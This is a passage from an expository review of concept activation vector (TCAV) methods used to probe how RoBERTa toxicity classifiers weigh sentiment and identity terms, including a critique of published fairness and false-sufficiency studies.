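These errors carry over to the sensitivity. Pahde and colleagues built a two-number classifier whose output doesn't depend on a concept, like the a − b example above. The Pattern-CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero throughout, but with the normal as the CAV, the sensitivity changed with the direction of the unrelated variation. In image networks where they had inserted the concepts, the Pattern-CAV was closer than the normal to the true direction at every layer they measured, although the normal was better at detecting whether a concept was present.

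#### Why subtracting a baseline matters

The plain average has a different problem, because the average representation of negative sentences contains both the effect of negativity and everything those sentences share with text in general.

Suppose a classifier has the gradient (−1, 0.6) for every test text. Suppose also that the average representation is (1, 1) for random texts, (1, 2) for examples of a negative concept, and (1, 1.2) for examples of a neutral concept.

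| | Average | Sensitivity, plain average | TCAV score | Sensitivity, difference from random texts | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concept | (1, 2) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Neutral concept | (1, 1.2) | −0.28 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

The neutral concept scores 0 with one method and 1 with the other, although the classifier and the examples are the same. The average for any concept is the average for random texts plus what the concept adds. A step along the random-text average changes the logit by −1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.4 per unit, so the plain average for every concept includes this −0.4. A concept therefore gets a positive sensitivity only if its own contribution is above 0.4.

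Something similar may have happened in the 2022 study, where random tweets scored 0 for every label. With plain averages, we would expect this if a step towards average text lowers the logits. Templates with neutral and positive adjectives also scored 0 for every label, and Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded that the classifier does not react to the template's sentence structure. But the template could have a small positive effect that the shared part outweighs, as with the neutral concept in the table.

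Subtracting a baseline requires choosing one. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a concept activation vector (CAV) can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of texts without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues found the same in a skin cancer task, where using a different set of images without the concept substantially changed the CAV's meaning.

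Subtracting the average of random tweets from the average of the sentiment templates leaves every difference between a sentence like "They are terrible" and a tweet, including length and grammar. Subtracting the average of the neutral templates instead removes most of these differences. In the example, the result is (1, 2) − (1, 1.2) = (0, 0.8), with a sensitivity of 0.48. Kim and colleagues call a CAV that contrasts two concepts a relative CAV, though they compute it with a linear classifier.

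The choice of baseline also matters because the difference between averages includes any other concept that is more common in one set than in the other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends taking both sets from the same class. For toxicity, that would mean comparing negative toxic comments with other toxic comments, so that the direction for negativity doesn't include toxicity.

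### Counting signs or measuring sizes

Even with a good baseline, the TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. In the table, the two concepts have sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.12, and both score 1. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes size into account, and the 2023 toxicity study introduced one:

TCAV_mag = (1/|X|) × (the sum of S(x) over all test texts with S(x) > 0),

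where |X| is the number of test texts. In the example, it gives 0.60 for the negative concept and 0.12 for the neutral one.

The two measures can rank concepts in opposite orders. If a concept has a sensitivity of 0.1 for each of four texts, its TCAV score is 1 and its magnitude is 0.1. If a second concept has sensitivities of 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, its TCAV score is 0.25 and its magnitude is 0.225. The magnitude leaves out negative sensitivities, so it would stay at 0.225 even if the three negative values were each −5.

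Magnitudes are also hard to compare between classifiers. Dividing every number in a classifier's representation by ten and multiplying the weights applied to it by ten leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the gradient ten times as large. The magnitude measured with a CAV of length 1 also becomes ten times as large. A difference between averages that keeps its original length avoids this, because it shrinks by the same factor as the representation. The TCAV score has the advantage of counting only signs, so this rescaling doesn't change it.

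The 2023 study uses its magnitudes only to compare classifiers and includes a warning against reading them as absolute scores. All three classifiers use the RoBERTa design, which makes the comparison more reasonable, but fine-tuning could still have left their representations on different scales.

### Testing against chance

Any set of texts yields a CAV, even if the texts have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore computed the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random examples each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, the value they expected from a meaningless direction.

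For text classifiers, 0.5 can be the wrong comparison. With plain averages, random tweets scored 0, so even this meaningless concept would have been highly significant in a test against 0.5. In the 2023 study, which used normals, random concepts averaged between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.4. It is safer to compare concepts with random concepts, as both toxicity studies did, than with a fixed value.

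A single run is also weak evidence, because with a spread of 0.4 one random CAV can easily score close to 1. Averaging many runs fixes this, but the researcher decides how many to do, and with enough runs even a small difference becomes significant. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and 500 runs, the standard error is 0.4/√500, or about 0.018, so an average of 0.54 already differs significantly from 0.5. Significance here means that the result is unlikely to come from the sampling of examples. The effect may still be small, and another researcher's list of negative adjectives may give a different result.

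More examples don't always make the TCAV score more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a concept activation vector (CAV) falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, tables and text, including a film review classifier with concepts defined by lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as N grew. If a text's true sensitivity to a concept is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, and this can happen to many texts at once.

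Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples across several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. For a stable CAV, they recommend using as many examples as possible in one run and taking the difference between averages, which gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose computing one CAV from all the examples instead of splitting them, and replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one. Each text contributes Φ(S(x)/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of S(x) due to the sampling of examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.3, the neutral concept in the table contributes Φ(0.4) = 0.66 instead of 1, while the negative concept contributes Φ(2) = 0.98.

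This makes borderline cases more stable, but it measures confidence in the sign of the effect rather than how large the effect is. With a hundred times as many examples, τ would fall to about 0.03, and the neutral concept would again contribute almost exactly 1. A researcher who wants to know how much a concept matters still needs the size of the effect.

### Building the concepts in

All these difficulties arise because researchers look for a concept in a network that nobody designed to represent it. A concept bottleneck model avoids the search by making concepts a layer of the network. The first part of the model scores each concept on a list that people chose, and the second part computes the label from those scores alone.

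A toxicity classifier of this kind might predict scores c₁, c₂ and c₃ for hostility, profanity and threats, and then compute the logit as w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃. The weight on hostility would be visible and the same for every group, as procedural fairness seems to require. The classifier could still treat groups unequally through the concept scores, because an ordinary neural network predicts them and may give "Muslims are grieving" a higher hostility score than the same sentence about another group.

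The name of a concept score can also be misleading. Nicolson and colleagues cite work on images in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the picture far from the relevant object. The equivalent in text would be a hostility score that depends on the comment's topic.

Concept bottleneck models also need training texts with a label for every concept, and they don't help with an existing classifier. A later variant, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, addresses this by starting with a trained network. It computes a CAV for each concept, takes the dot product of each text's representation with every CAV, and trains a new linear classifier on the results. Pahde and colleagues think normals may suit this purpose better than Pattern-CAVs, because the new classifier relies on detecting whether a concept is present and can compensate for somewhat inaccurate directions.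 However, the resulting weights describe the new classifier, so if a website continues to use *unbiased-toxic-roberta* with its original classification head, they don't show how that head weighs hostility.

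## Does a toxicity classifier use sentiment the same way for every group?

In 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded that *unbiased-toxic-roberta* uses sentiment differently for different groups. For example, a small step towards sentences like "Black people are wonderful" raised the toxicity logit for 92% of random tweets.

As with the word swaps, there are two possible explanations. The classifier may give sentiment less weight in comments about Black people, or it may add a fixed amount to the logit whenever a comment mentions them. The published scores are good evidence that it adds fixed amounts that differ between groups, but they leave mostly unsettled whether it also weights sentiment differently.

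### A classifier trained to reduce bias

Hanu trained the classifier for a public competition on reducing bias in toxicity detection. The competition's measure combined the AUC on all comments with the three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had proposed for each group. The classifier scored 93.74 out of 100. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that this approach made the classifier less biased on harmless sentences containing identity terms.

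Nejadgholi and colleagues chose this classifier partly because it has good outcome measures. If it still treated groups unequally in its internal processing, that would show that optimising for fair outcomes does not guarantee a fair procedure. They also wanted to compare several kinds of toxicity, and this classifier's labels all come from one rating scheme, while different classifiers often use the same label for different things.

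They tested six labels: Toxicity, Obscene, Identity Attack, Insult, Threat and Sexual Explicit. They left out Severe Toxicity because more than half of the raters had chosen it for only eight of the 1.8 million training comments.

Unitary warns that the classifier's Hugging Face version gives different results from the one in its own software library, Detoxify. The study used the Hugging Face version, so someone who repeats it with Detoxify may get somewhat different scores.

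### Sentiment without a named group

The study first used the template "They are [adjective]" with adjectives from each of the five levels of sentiment. The adjectives were the most common suitable ones in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. For each level, the researchers computed 100 CAVs, each a plain average of 50 sentences, and averaged their TCAV scores on 1,000 random tweets.

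As controls, they added a concept made of swear words in the same template, which they expected to score high, and one made of random tweets, which they expected to score low. They also made a deliberately incoherent concept by mixing the very negative sentences with the very positive ones.

To check the classifier's actual output, they appended the example sentences to random tweets and recorded how much each label's probability changed. The results for Toxicity and Insult follow.

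| Concept | Toxicity: TCAV score | Toxicity: change in probability | Insult: TCAV score | Insult: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | +0.22 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | +0.12 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Swear words | 0.88 | +0.27 | 0.89 | +0.16 |
| Random tweets | 0 | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |
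| Very negative and very positive, mixed | 0.01 | +0.11 | 0.09 | +0.09 |

For the other four labels, every level of sentiment scored 0 or 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues find this reasonable, since those labels should depend on things like profanity, identity terms or threats of violence. Swear words scored 0.75 for Obscene and 0.70 for Sexual Explicit.

They conclude that the classifier has learned negative sentiment as an important feature for Toxicity and Insult. The changes in probability support this, at least for sentences of this form. Appending "They are terrible" or a similar sentence greatly raises a tweet's predicted probability of being toxic, and appending "They are wonderful" doesn't.

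The score of 0.47 for negative sentiment is less stable than the others. Its standard deviation across the 100 CAVs was 0.26, compared with 0.04 for very negative sentiment, so it depends a lot on which 50 adjectives go into the average.

### Sentiment about named groups

For the main experiment, the researchers replaced "They" with the names of seven groups. They took the names from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors. They also tried "These people" and "These things" for comparison. The scores for Toxicity were:

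| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
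| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues treat the scores for "These people" as the pattern a fair classifier should show for every group, with high toxicity scores for negative sentences and low scores for the rest. Only the scores for women come close to this pattern. Even very positive sentences about Muslims, Black people and gay people score above 0.5.

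The pattern for Identity Attack is more extreme. Very positive sentences scored 0.97 for Muslims and 0.99 for Black people and gay people, while the score for disabled people was 0 at every level of sentiment. For Insult, neutral sentences scored between 0.69 and 0.95 for five of the groups and 0 for women and disabled people.

Sentences about gay people scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for Sexual Explicit at every level of sentiment, while sentences about other groups did not score above 0 for that label. Negative and very negative sentences about Muslims scored about 0.33 for Threat.

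The researchers think these scores show that the classifier is oversensitive to some identity terms, so that "even highly positive sentiment cannot cancel out" their effect. They say it is undersensitive to sentiment about disabled people. To fix this, they suggest adding training comments that are positive about Muslims, Black people and gay people, and very negative comments about disabled people.

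Some of their statements go further than their scores. They write that "Black people are wonderful" makes the Insult label more likely, but very positive sentences about Black people scored 0 for Insult, and positive ones only 0.14. They also write that the classifier isn't sensitive even to very negative sentiment about disabled people, although those sentences scored 0.41 for Toxicity and 0.70 for Insult. (The published Obscene and Threat scores for disabled people repeat the Toxicity and Insult scores digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

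The paper also doesn't report how the probability changes for the named groups, so its only evidence for the claim about "Black people are wonderful" is the gradient. Appending the sentence to some tweets would have tested the claim directly.

Apart from the narrow template, Nejadgholi and colleagues mention several limits themselves. The list of groups is incomplete, and the name chosen for a group can itself carry a bias, as with "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats". The method can't detect bias against texts written by a group. They also warn that a classifier that shows the expected pattern isn't necessarily fair.

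The top two rows of the table show another limit. "They" and "These people" mean nearly the same thing and name no group, yet negative sentences scored 0.47 with "They" and 0.83 with "These people". If that gap of 0.36 appeared between two groups, it could easily look like discrimination.

### Splitting a score into three parts

Nejadgholi and colleagues don't discuss the following explanation, which comes from applying their own formulas to their published scores.

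Each CAV in the study is the average representation of sentences about one group at one level of sentiment. This average can be written as a sum:

average = baseline + group part + sentiment part + remainder.

The baseline is whatever all the sentences share, including what they share with text in general. The group part is what changes when another group replaces "They", and the sentiment part is what changes when the adjectives are positive or negative instead of neutral. The remainder is anything specific to a combination of group and sentiment, such as an effect that negative adjectives have only in sentences about women.

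In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) studied sums of this kind in CLIP, a network that represents both text and images. One example combines three colours with two objects to give six phrases, such as "a red bike". They proved that averaging finds the parts that leave the smallest remainder. The part for "green", for instance, is the average of the vectors for the green phrases minus the average for all six phrases. They also point out that "green house" has a meaning of its own, which a sum of parts would miss.

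Sensitivity is a dot product, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the sensitivity splits in the same way. If the remainder is negligible, then

S(x) = B + G + E,

where B comes from the baseline, G from the group and E from the sentiment.

In an example with invented numbers, B is −0.5 for every tweet. E is +0.7 for very negative sentiment, 0 for neutral and −0.3 for very positive. G is 0 for "They", +0.9 for Muslims and −0.3 for disabled people.

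| Subject | Very negative | Neutral | Very positive | TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | −0.5 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Muslims | −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Disabled people | −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.7 = −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

These scores look much like the published ones, even though the classifier in the example gives sentiment the same weight in all three cases. Going from very positive to very negative always adds 1.0. The scores differ only because the group part, or offset, moves all three sensitivities up or down together, and the TCAV score depends only on which of them are above zero. This makes the classifier seem to respond to sentiment for "They", to react to Muslims whatever the sentiment, and to ignore sentiment about disabled people.

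The result for disabled people also depends on the baseline. Without the −0.5, their sensitivities would be 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6, and their scores would be 1, 0 and 0. "They" would score the same, since a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive. The apparent insensitivity would disappear even though the classifier hadn't changed.

The opposite error is also possible, because a classifier can weight sentiment differently for two groups and still give them the same scores. Suppose it gives sentiment twice the usual weight for a group with no offset, so that E is +1.4, 0 and −0.6. The sensitivities are then 0.9, −0.5 and −1.1, and the scores are 1, 0 and 0, the same as for "They".

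### Is the baseline really negative?

The example needs a baseline that lowers the logit, and the score of 0 for random tweets suggests that there is one. Nejadgholi and colleagues treat a score of 0 as a lack of sensitivity, but Schnoor and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as a neutral influence and a score near 0 as a mostly negative one. Wenkmann and Garreau also read a low score as a strong negative effect. It makes sense for ordinary text to lower a toxicity classifier's logit, since ordinary text is mostly harmless.

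The same thing happened in an earlier study by the same team, *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022). Random tweets scored 0 for all five classifiers they tested, which were trained on different collections of comments and tweets. They had first used normals as CAVs, but switched to plain averages because the results depended so heavily on the choice of random texts that they couldn't reproduce them.

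CAVs computed as averages are more stable, but some of that stability may come from the baseline, which is the same in every CAV and can shift all the scores in one direction. When Nejadgholi and colleagues went back to computing CAVs as normals in 2023, random concepts scored 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.

The changes in probability suggest the same thing. Appending neutral sentences raised the probability of Insult by 0.02 on average, and appending random tweets raised that of Toxicity by 0.03, yet both concepts scored 0. A few tweets with large increases could explain this mismatch. A simpler explanation is that a step along a plain average includes a component that lowers the probability, which appending a sentence doesn't.

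Research on other language models shows how large a baseline can be. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the representations of fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, a text-generating model. For all three genres, the five tokens closest to the average were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average for general text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

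Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) subtract a baseline for the same reason in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They explain that without this step, the component that all words share dominates any comparison between two words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how large this shared component is in GPT-2. In the last layer, the average over all token types has a length of 379, and the average for a single type typically lies only about 0.3 times that length away from it.

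None of these models is a toxicity classifier, and fine-tuning could have changed the geometry. But judging by these models, each CAV in the 2022 study is probably mostly baseline, with the group and the sentiment adding fairly little.

### How well does the sum fit?

The split into three parts explains the scores only if the remainder is small. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested this on 2,458 dialogue sentences with labels for what each mentions, such as a location or a film genre. They computed a vector for each label, added the vectors for a held-out combination of labels, and compared the sum with the actual average for that combination.

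For the CLS vector of BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, the cosine similarity between the actual vector and the sum was 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With shuffled labels it was still 0.91, another sign of a large baseline. A ranking test separates the right labels from the shuffled ones more clearly. In that test, the actual vector was among the five closest to the sum for 48% of the combinations.

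In a BERT model designed to compare sentences, the similarity fell from 0.94 in the second-to-last layer to 0.78 in the last. Guo and colleagues suggest that last layers specialise in the model's task. That is a reason for caution here, because the 2022 study used the last layer of a network fine-tuned for toxicity.

Adjectives and nouns combine fairly simply in some other models. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that, in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. But colours are an easy case, whereas the same adjective can be a compliment when applied to one group and condescending when applied to another. A good toxicity classifier should distinguish the two uses.

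The published scores suggest that the sum may leave something out. Sentences about women scored much lower than those about trans people when neutral (0.24 against 0.78), but higher when negative (0.99 against 0.93). The same reversal appears between women and immigrants. If each group's offset were constant, the group with the higher score for neutral sentences would score at least as high for negative ones. The reversal could mean that sentiment has more weight in sentences about women.

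The crossover could also arise with equal weights, if a group's offset varies from tweet to tweet. Suppose there are four tweets, with the baseline and sentiment parts from the table. Group A's offset is +0.3 for every tweet, while group B's is +0.6 for three tweets and −0.6 for the fourth. A then scores 1 for very negative sentences and 0 for neutral ones, while B scores 0.75 for both. The order reverses even though sentiment has the same weight for both groups. Since the gradient does vary from tweet to tweet, the crossover is a reason to look for unequal weights but doesn't establish them.

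### The test with mixed sentences

Averaging also affects the experiment with mixed sentences. Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to show that the TCAV score detects something that changes in probability miss. Appending sentences from the mixed concept raised the probability of Toxicity by 0.11, almost as much as the 0.12 for negative sentences. But the TCAV score was only 0.01 for the mixed concept, compared with 0.47 for negative sentences. They concluded that the classifier has learned negative sentiment as a coherent feature, and that the mixed concept's low score reflects its incoherence.

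The measured change in probability is about the average of the changes for the two halves of the sentences. The very negative half raises the probability by 0.22 and the very positive half lowers it by 0.01, which gives a mean of 0.105, and the measured change was 0.11. For Insult, the changes are 0.17 and 0, which gives a mean of 0.085, and the measured change was 0.09.

For the TCAV score, the researchers averaged the representations before measuring sensitivity. In the invented example, very negative sentences have a sensitivity of 0.2 and very positive ones −0.8, so an equal mixture of the two has a sensitivity of −0.3 and scores 0. Mildly negative sentences with a sentiment part of +0.55 would have a sensitivity of 0.05 and score 1. The mixture scores lower because the positive sentences bring its average below zero.

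A CAV computed as an average doesn't reflect how varied the examples were. Any coherent set of sentences with the same average as the mixture would get the same CAV and the same score. The experiment therefore can't show that the score measures coherence.

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko had already used this effect in an earlier study to measure how explicit an abusive tweet is. They averaged the new tweet's representation with those of two explicitly abusive tweets. If the new tweet was only implicitly abusive, it tended to change the average enough to lower the TCAV score. They treated the lower score as information about the new tweet, which is reasonable when the other two are known to be explicitly abusive. With the mixed concept, they used the same kind of drop to draw a conclusion about what the classifier had learned.

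### A measurement that would decide

To find out whether sentiment has the same weight for every group, one can measure its effect within each group. For Muslims, one subtracts the average representation of "Muslims are [very positive adjective]" from that of "Muslims are [very negative adjective]". Both averages contain the baseline and the part for Muslims, so these cancel, leaving the effect of sentiment in sentences about Muslims.

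In the invented example, the sensitivity to this difference is 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0 for "They", 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 for Muslims and −0.1 − (−1.1) = 1.0 for disabled people. If the classifier gave sentiment only half the usual weight for disabled people, the sensitivities for that group would be −0.45, −0.8 and −0.95. The group's TCAV scores would all still be 0, but the difference would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, which would reveal the unequal weight.

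This is close to the relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues, but they count how often the sensitivity is positive. In the example, the sensitivity to the difference is positive for every group, so every group would score 1. The comparison instead needs the average size of the sensitivity, and the difference vectors have to keep their original lengths. If the researcher scaled them all to length 1, a group whose representation barely changes with sentiment could look the same as one whose representation changes a lot.

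Every group's averages should use the same adjectives, and repeating the calculation with different samples of adjectives would show how much the results vary by chance. "They" and "These people" are a useful baseline. If their values differ by 20%, a 20% difference between Muslims and immigrants is weak evidence of discrimination.

All of this takes little work, because Nejadgholi and colleagues published their code and data and the calculation needs no new labels. If the values are about equal, the published differences come from offsets. If the value for disabled people is much smaller than the rest, Nejadgholi and colleagues were right that the classifier neglects sentiment about them.

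One gap would remain, because the study computed its gradients at random tweets, most of which presumably mention none of these groups. The classification head uses tanh, so the same change in sentiment may have a different effect when a comment mentions Muslims. To check this, one could repeat the measurement on test texts that mention each group, or compare the logits of complete sentences, for example by testing whether replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" raises the logit by the same amount for every group.

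### An offset is unfair too

Even if the differences come from offsets, the classifier still isn't fair. Suppose that mentioning Muslims adds 0.9 to a comment's toxicity logit. A comment with a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.62, and a website that removes everything above 0.5 would now remove it. A plainly harmless comment would only go from 0.01 to 0.02, so the people affected would mostly be those who write about Muslims in borderline language, perhaps while arguing or describing abuse. A negative offset is also harmful. If mentioning disabled people subtracts 0.3 from the logit, an abusive comment at 0.55 would drop to 0.48 and stay up.

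Such offsets probably come from unbalanced training data, the cause that Dixon and colleagues identified in 2017. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes the problem as still common.

The attempt to reduce bias may have contributed. Hanu trained the network to recognise which groups a comment mentions, which probably gave the CLS vector a strong group part. Muslims, Black people and gay people, who have the highest scores, were among the groups with the most labels for this task. But women were too, and their scores for neutral and positive sentences are much lower, so this can't be the whole explanation.

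Some offset is hard to avoid for Identity Attack, because a comment can't attack a group without referring to it in some way. This may justify a higher score for neutral sentences, but it hardly justifies a score of 0.99 for very positive ones.

An offset alone doesn't make the classifier's procedure unfair in the sense that Nejadgholi and colleagues use, because that depends on the weights, and an offset leaves the weight of sentiment unchanged. In their abstract, they make the weaker claim that identity terms outweigh sentiment, and offsets are enough to support that. An offset is, however, procedurally unfair in the sense that Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues studied, because it penalizes a comment for something most people would say shouldn't count at all.

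How to fix the classifier depends on whether it has an offset or unequal weights. Dixon and colleagues reduced an offset by adding harmless texts containing the affected terms, and the positive comments that Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend would probably work the same way. Correcting unequal weights would require correctly labeled hostile and friendly comments about each group, so that the network could learn that hostility matters equally for all of them. If the classifier has only offsets, a word-swap test would also find them, without access to the network's parameters.

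## Can a classifier rely too heavily on a relevant concept?

A classifier can be unfair even if it gives a concept the same weight for every group. Suppose it weights negative words so heavily that it flags almost every comment containing one, whichever group the comment is about. This satisfies procedural fairness because the weight is the same for everyone. But people who face discrimination often describe it in negative words, so the classifier will flag many of their harmless comments.

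Nejadgholi and colleagues studied this error in 2023 and called it false sufficiency, meaning that the classifier treats a relevant concept as enough on its own to determine the label.

### Relevant, but not enough

A text can express negative emotion without being abusive, so a classifier that labels every text with negative emotion as abusive has learned something false. Real classifiers make this mistake to varying degrees.

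Many researchers would call this a spurious correlation. According to *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), that term usually refers to a feature that is useful in the training data but unreliable in general, though papers often use it without a formal definition. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid the term because it usually implies that the feature is irrelevant and correlates with the label only through some third factor. Negative emotion is relevant to abuse, but the classifier makes the mistake of ignoring the context.

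Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities:

- The probability of necessity concerns texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

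A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because swapping "Spielberg" for another name doesn't make a good review bad. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, since removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but low on sufficiency. Negative words in abusive comments resemble "not". Replacing the negative word may remove the abuse, while adding one such as "oppressed" to a harmless comment rarely creates any. (Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious, so their vocabulary differs from that of the 2023 study.)

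The way to test whether a classifier relies too heavily on a concept depends on whether the concept is relevant to the label. A director's name is irrelevant, so one can change the name and check that the output stays the same. Changing the negative emotion in a text often should change the output, so the test has to keep the emotion and vary the context. A set of texts that all contain the concept but have different correct labels is called a challenge set.

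### Repeating hateful words to reject them

People who object to hateful statements often have to repeat them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply explaining that the claim "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes. The reply mentions the slander without using it against anyone.

They tested hate speech detectors on expert-written replies of this kind. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them, a RoBERTa hate speech classifier 18% and GPT-4 9%, with margins of error of 5 to 8 percentage points. They also asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. Across hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies where it answered this question incorrectly and 5% of those where it answered correctly. Failing to distinguish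 use from mention therefore probably causes some of the false alarms.

Commercial moderation services have the same problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five of these services and found that they flag too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs.

Profanity is another relevant concept that detectors rely on too heavily. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the Civil Comments data wrongly flags some emotional or political comments that harass nobody.

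### Three classifiers and a pair of sentences

Nejadgholi and colleagues compared three classifiers built on RoBERTa, which they named after their training data. Civil, which is Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, was trained on news comments. Jigsaw was trained on the same comments plus 160,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. TweetEval was trained on about 12,000 labelled tweets to detect offensive language.

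The challenge set came from HateCheck, the collection that also supplied the group names for the 2022 study. It had 140 hateful sentences such as "[group] are disgusting" and 140 harmless ones such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". All three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

To measure this, the researchers calculated each classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1, plotted accuracy against threshold, and subtracted the area under the curve from 1. They used all thresholds because websites choose different ones, depending on whether they worry more about missed abuse or false alarms. The resulting false sufficiency score was 0.41 for Civil, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval.

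This area is not the AUC of Borkan and colleagues, and it reduces to something simpler. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, the accuracy at threshold t is half the share of hateful sentences above t plus half the share of harmless sentences below t. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of hateful sentences above t equals their mean probability, m₁. The share of harmless sentences below t averages 1 − m₀, where m₀ is their mean probability. Therefore

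false sufficiency = ½ × (1 − (m₁ − m₀)).

A score of 0.41 means that Civil gave the hateful sentences a probability only 0.18 higher, on average, than the sentences denouncing them. For Jigsaw the gap was 0.20. TweetEval gave both kinds of sentence the same probability on average.

The formula also gives the score some weaknesses. A classifier that gave every sentence a probability of 0 would score 0.50, the same as TweetEval, although it ignores negative emotion. The high probabilities in the published distributions rule this out here. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence a probability of 0.51 and every harmless one 0.49 would score 0.49, although a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. Nejadgholi and colleagues would still count that against the classifier, because finding the right threshold takes labelled examples, which cost money.

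### Can concept scores replace the challenge set?

Testing with challenge sets requires writing one for each concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues hoped to avoid this with TCAV, which needs only a word list and a template. They filled "[group] are [emotion word]" with words for disgust and anger, and measured each classifier's sensitivity on 2,000 random tweets. The magnitude in the table is the average of the positive sensitivities, and the numbers in brackets are for random concepts.

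| Classifier | False sufficiency | TCAV score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

The magnitude distinguishes TweetEval from the other classifiers, but the TCAV score does not, because Jigsaw also scores 1. The researchers concluded from this that the two better classifiers associate negative emotion with abuse but do not rely on it too heavily.

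The results on their own challenge set contradict the second half of that conclusion. Civil and Jigsaw flagged most of the denouncements across a wide range of thresholds, and the study acknowledges elsewhere that all three classifiers have learned "a high sufficiency". The low magnitudes show at most that Civil and Jigsaw are less bad than TweetEval.

### Disgust, anger, sadness and fear

A second experiment treated four emotions separately and replaced the protected groups with other groups, such as doctors, football players and Canadians. For each emotion, the researchers wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled them with eight groups. One abusive template for disgust was "[group] are known for being trash", and one harmless template was "It's reasonable that [group] are feeling vindictive". They computed the concept scores from sentences of the form "They are [emotion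 word]".

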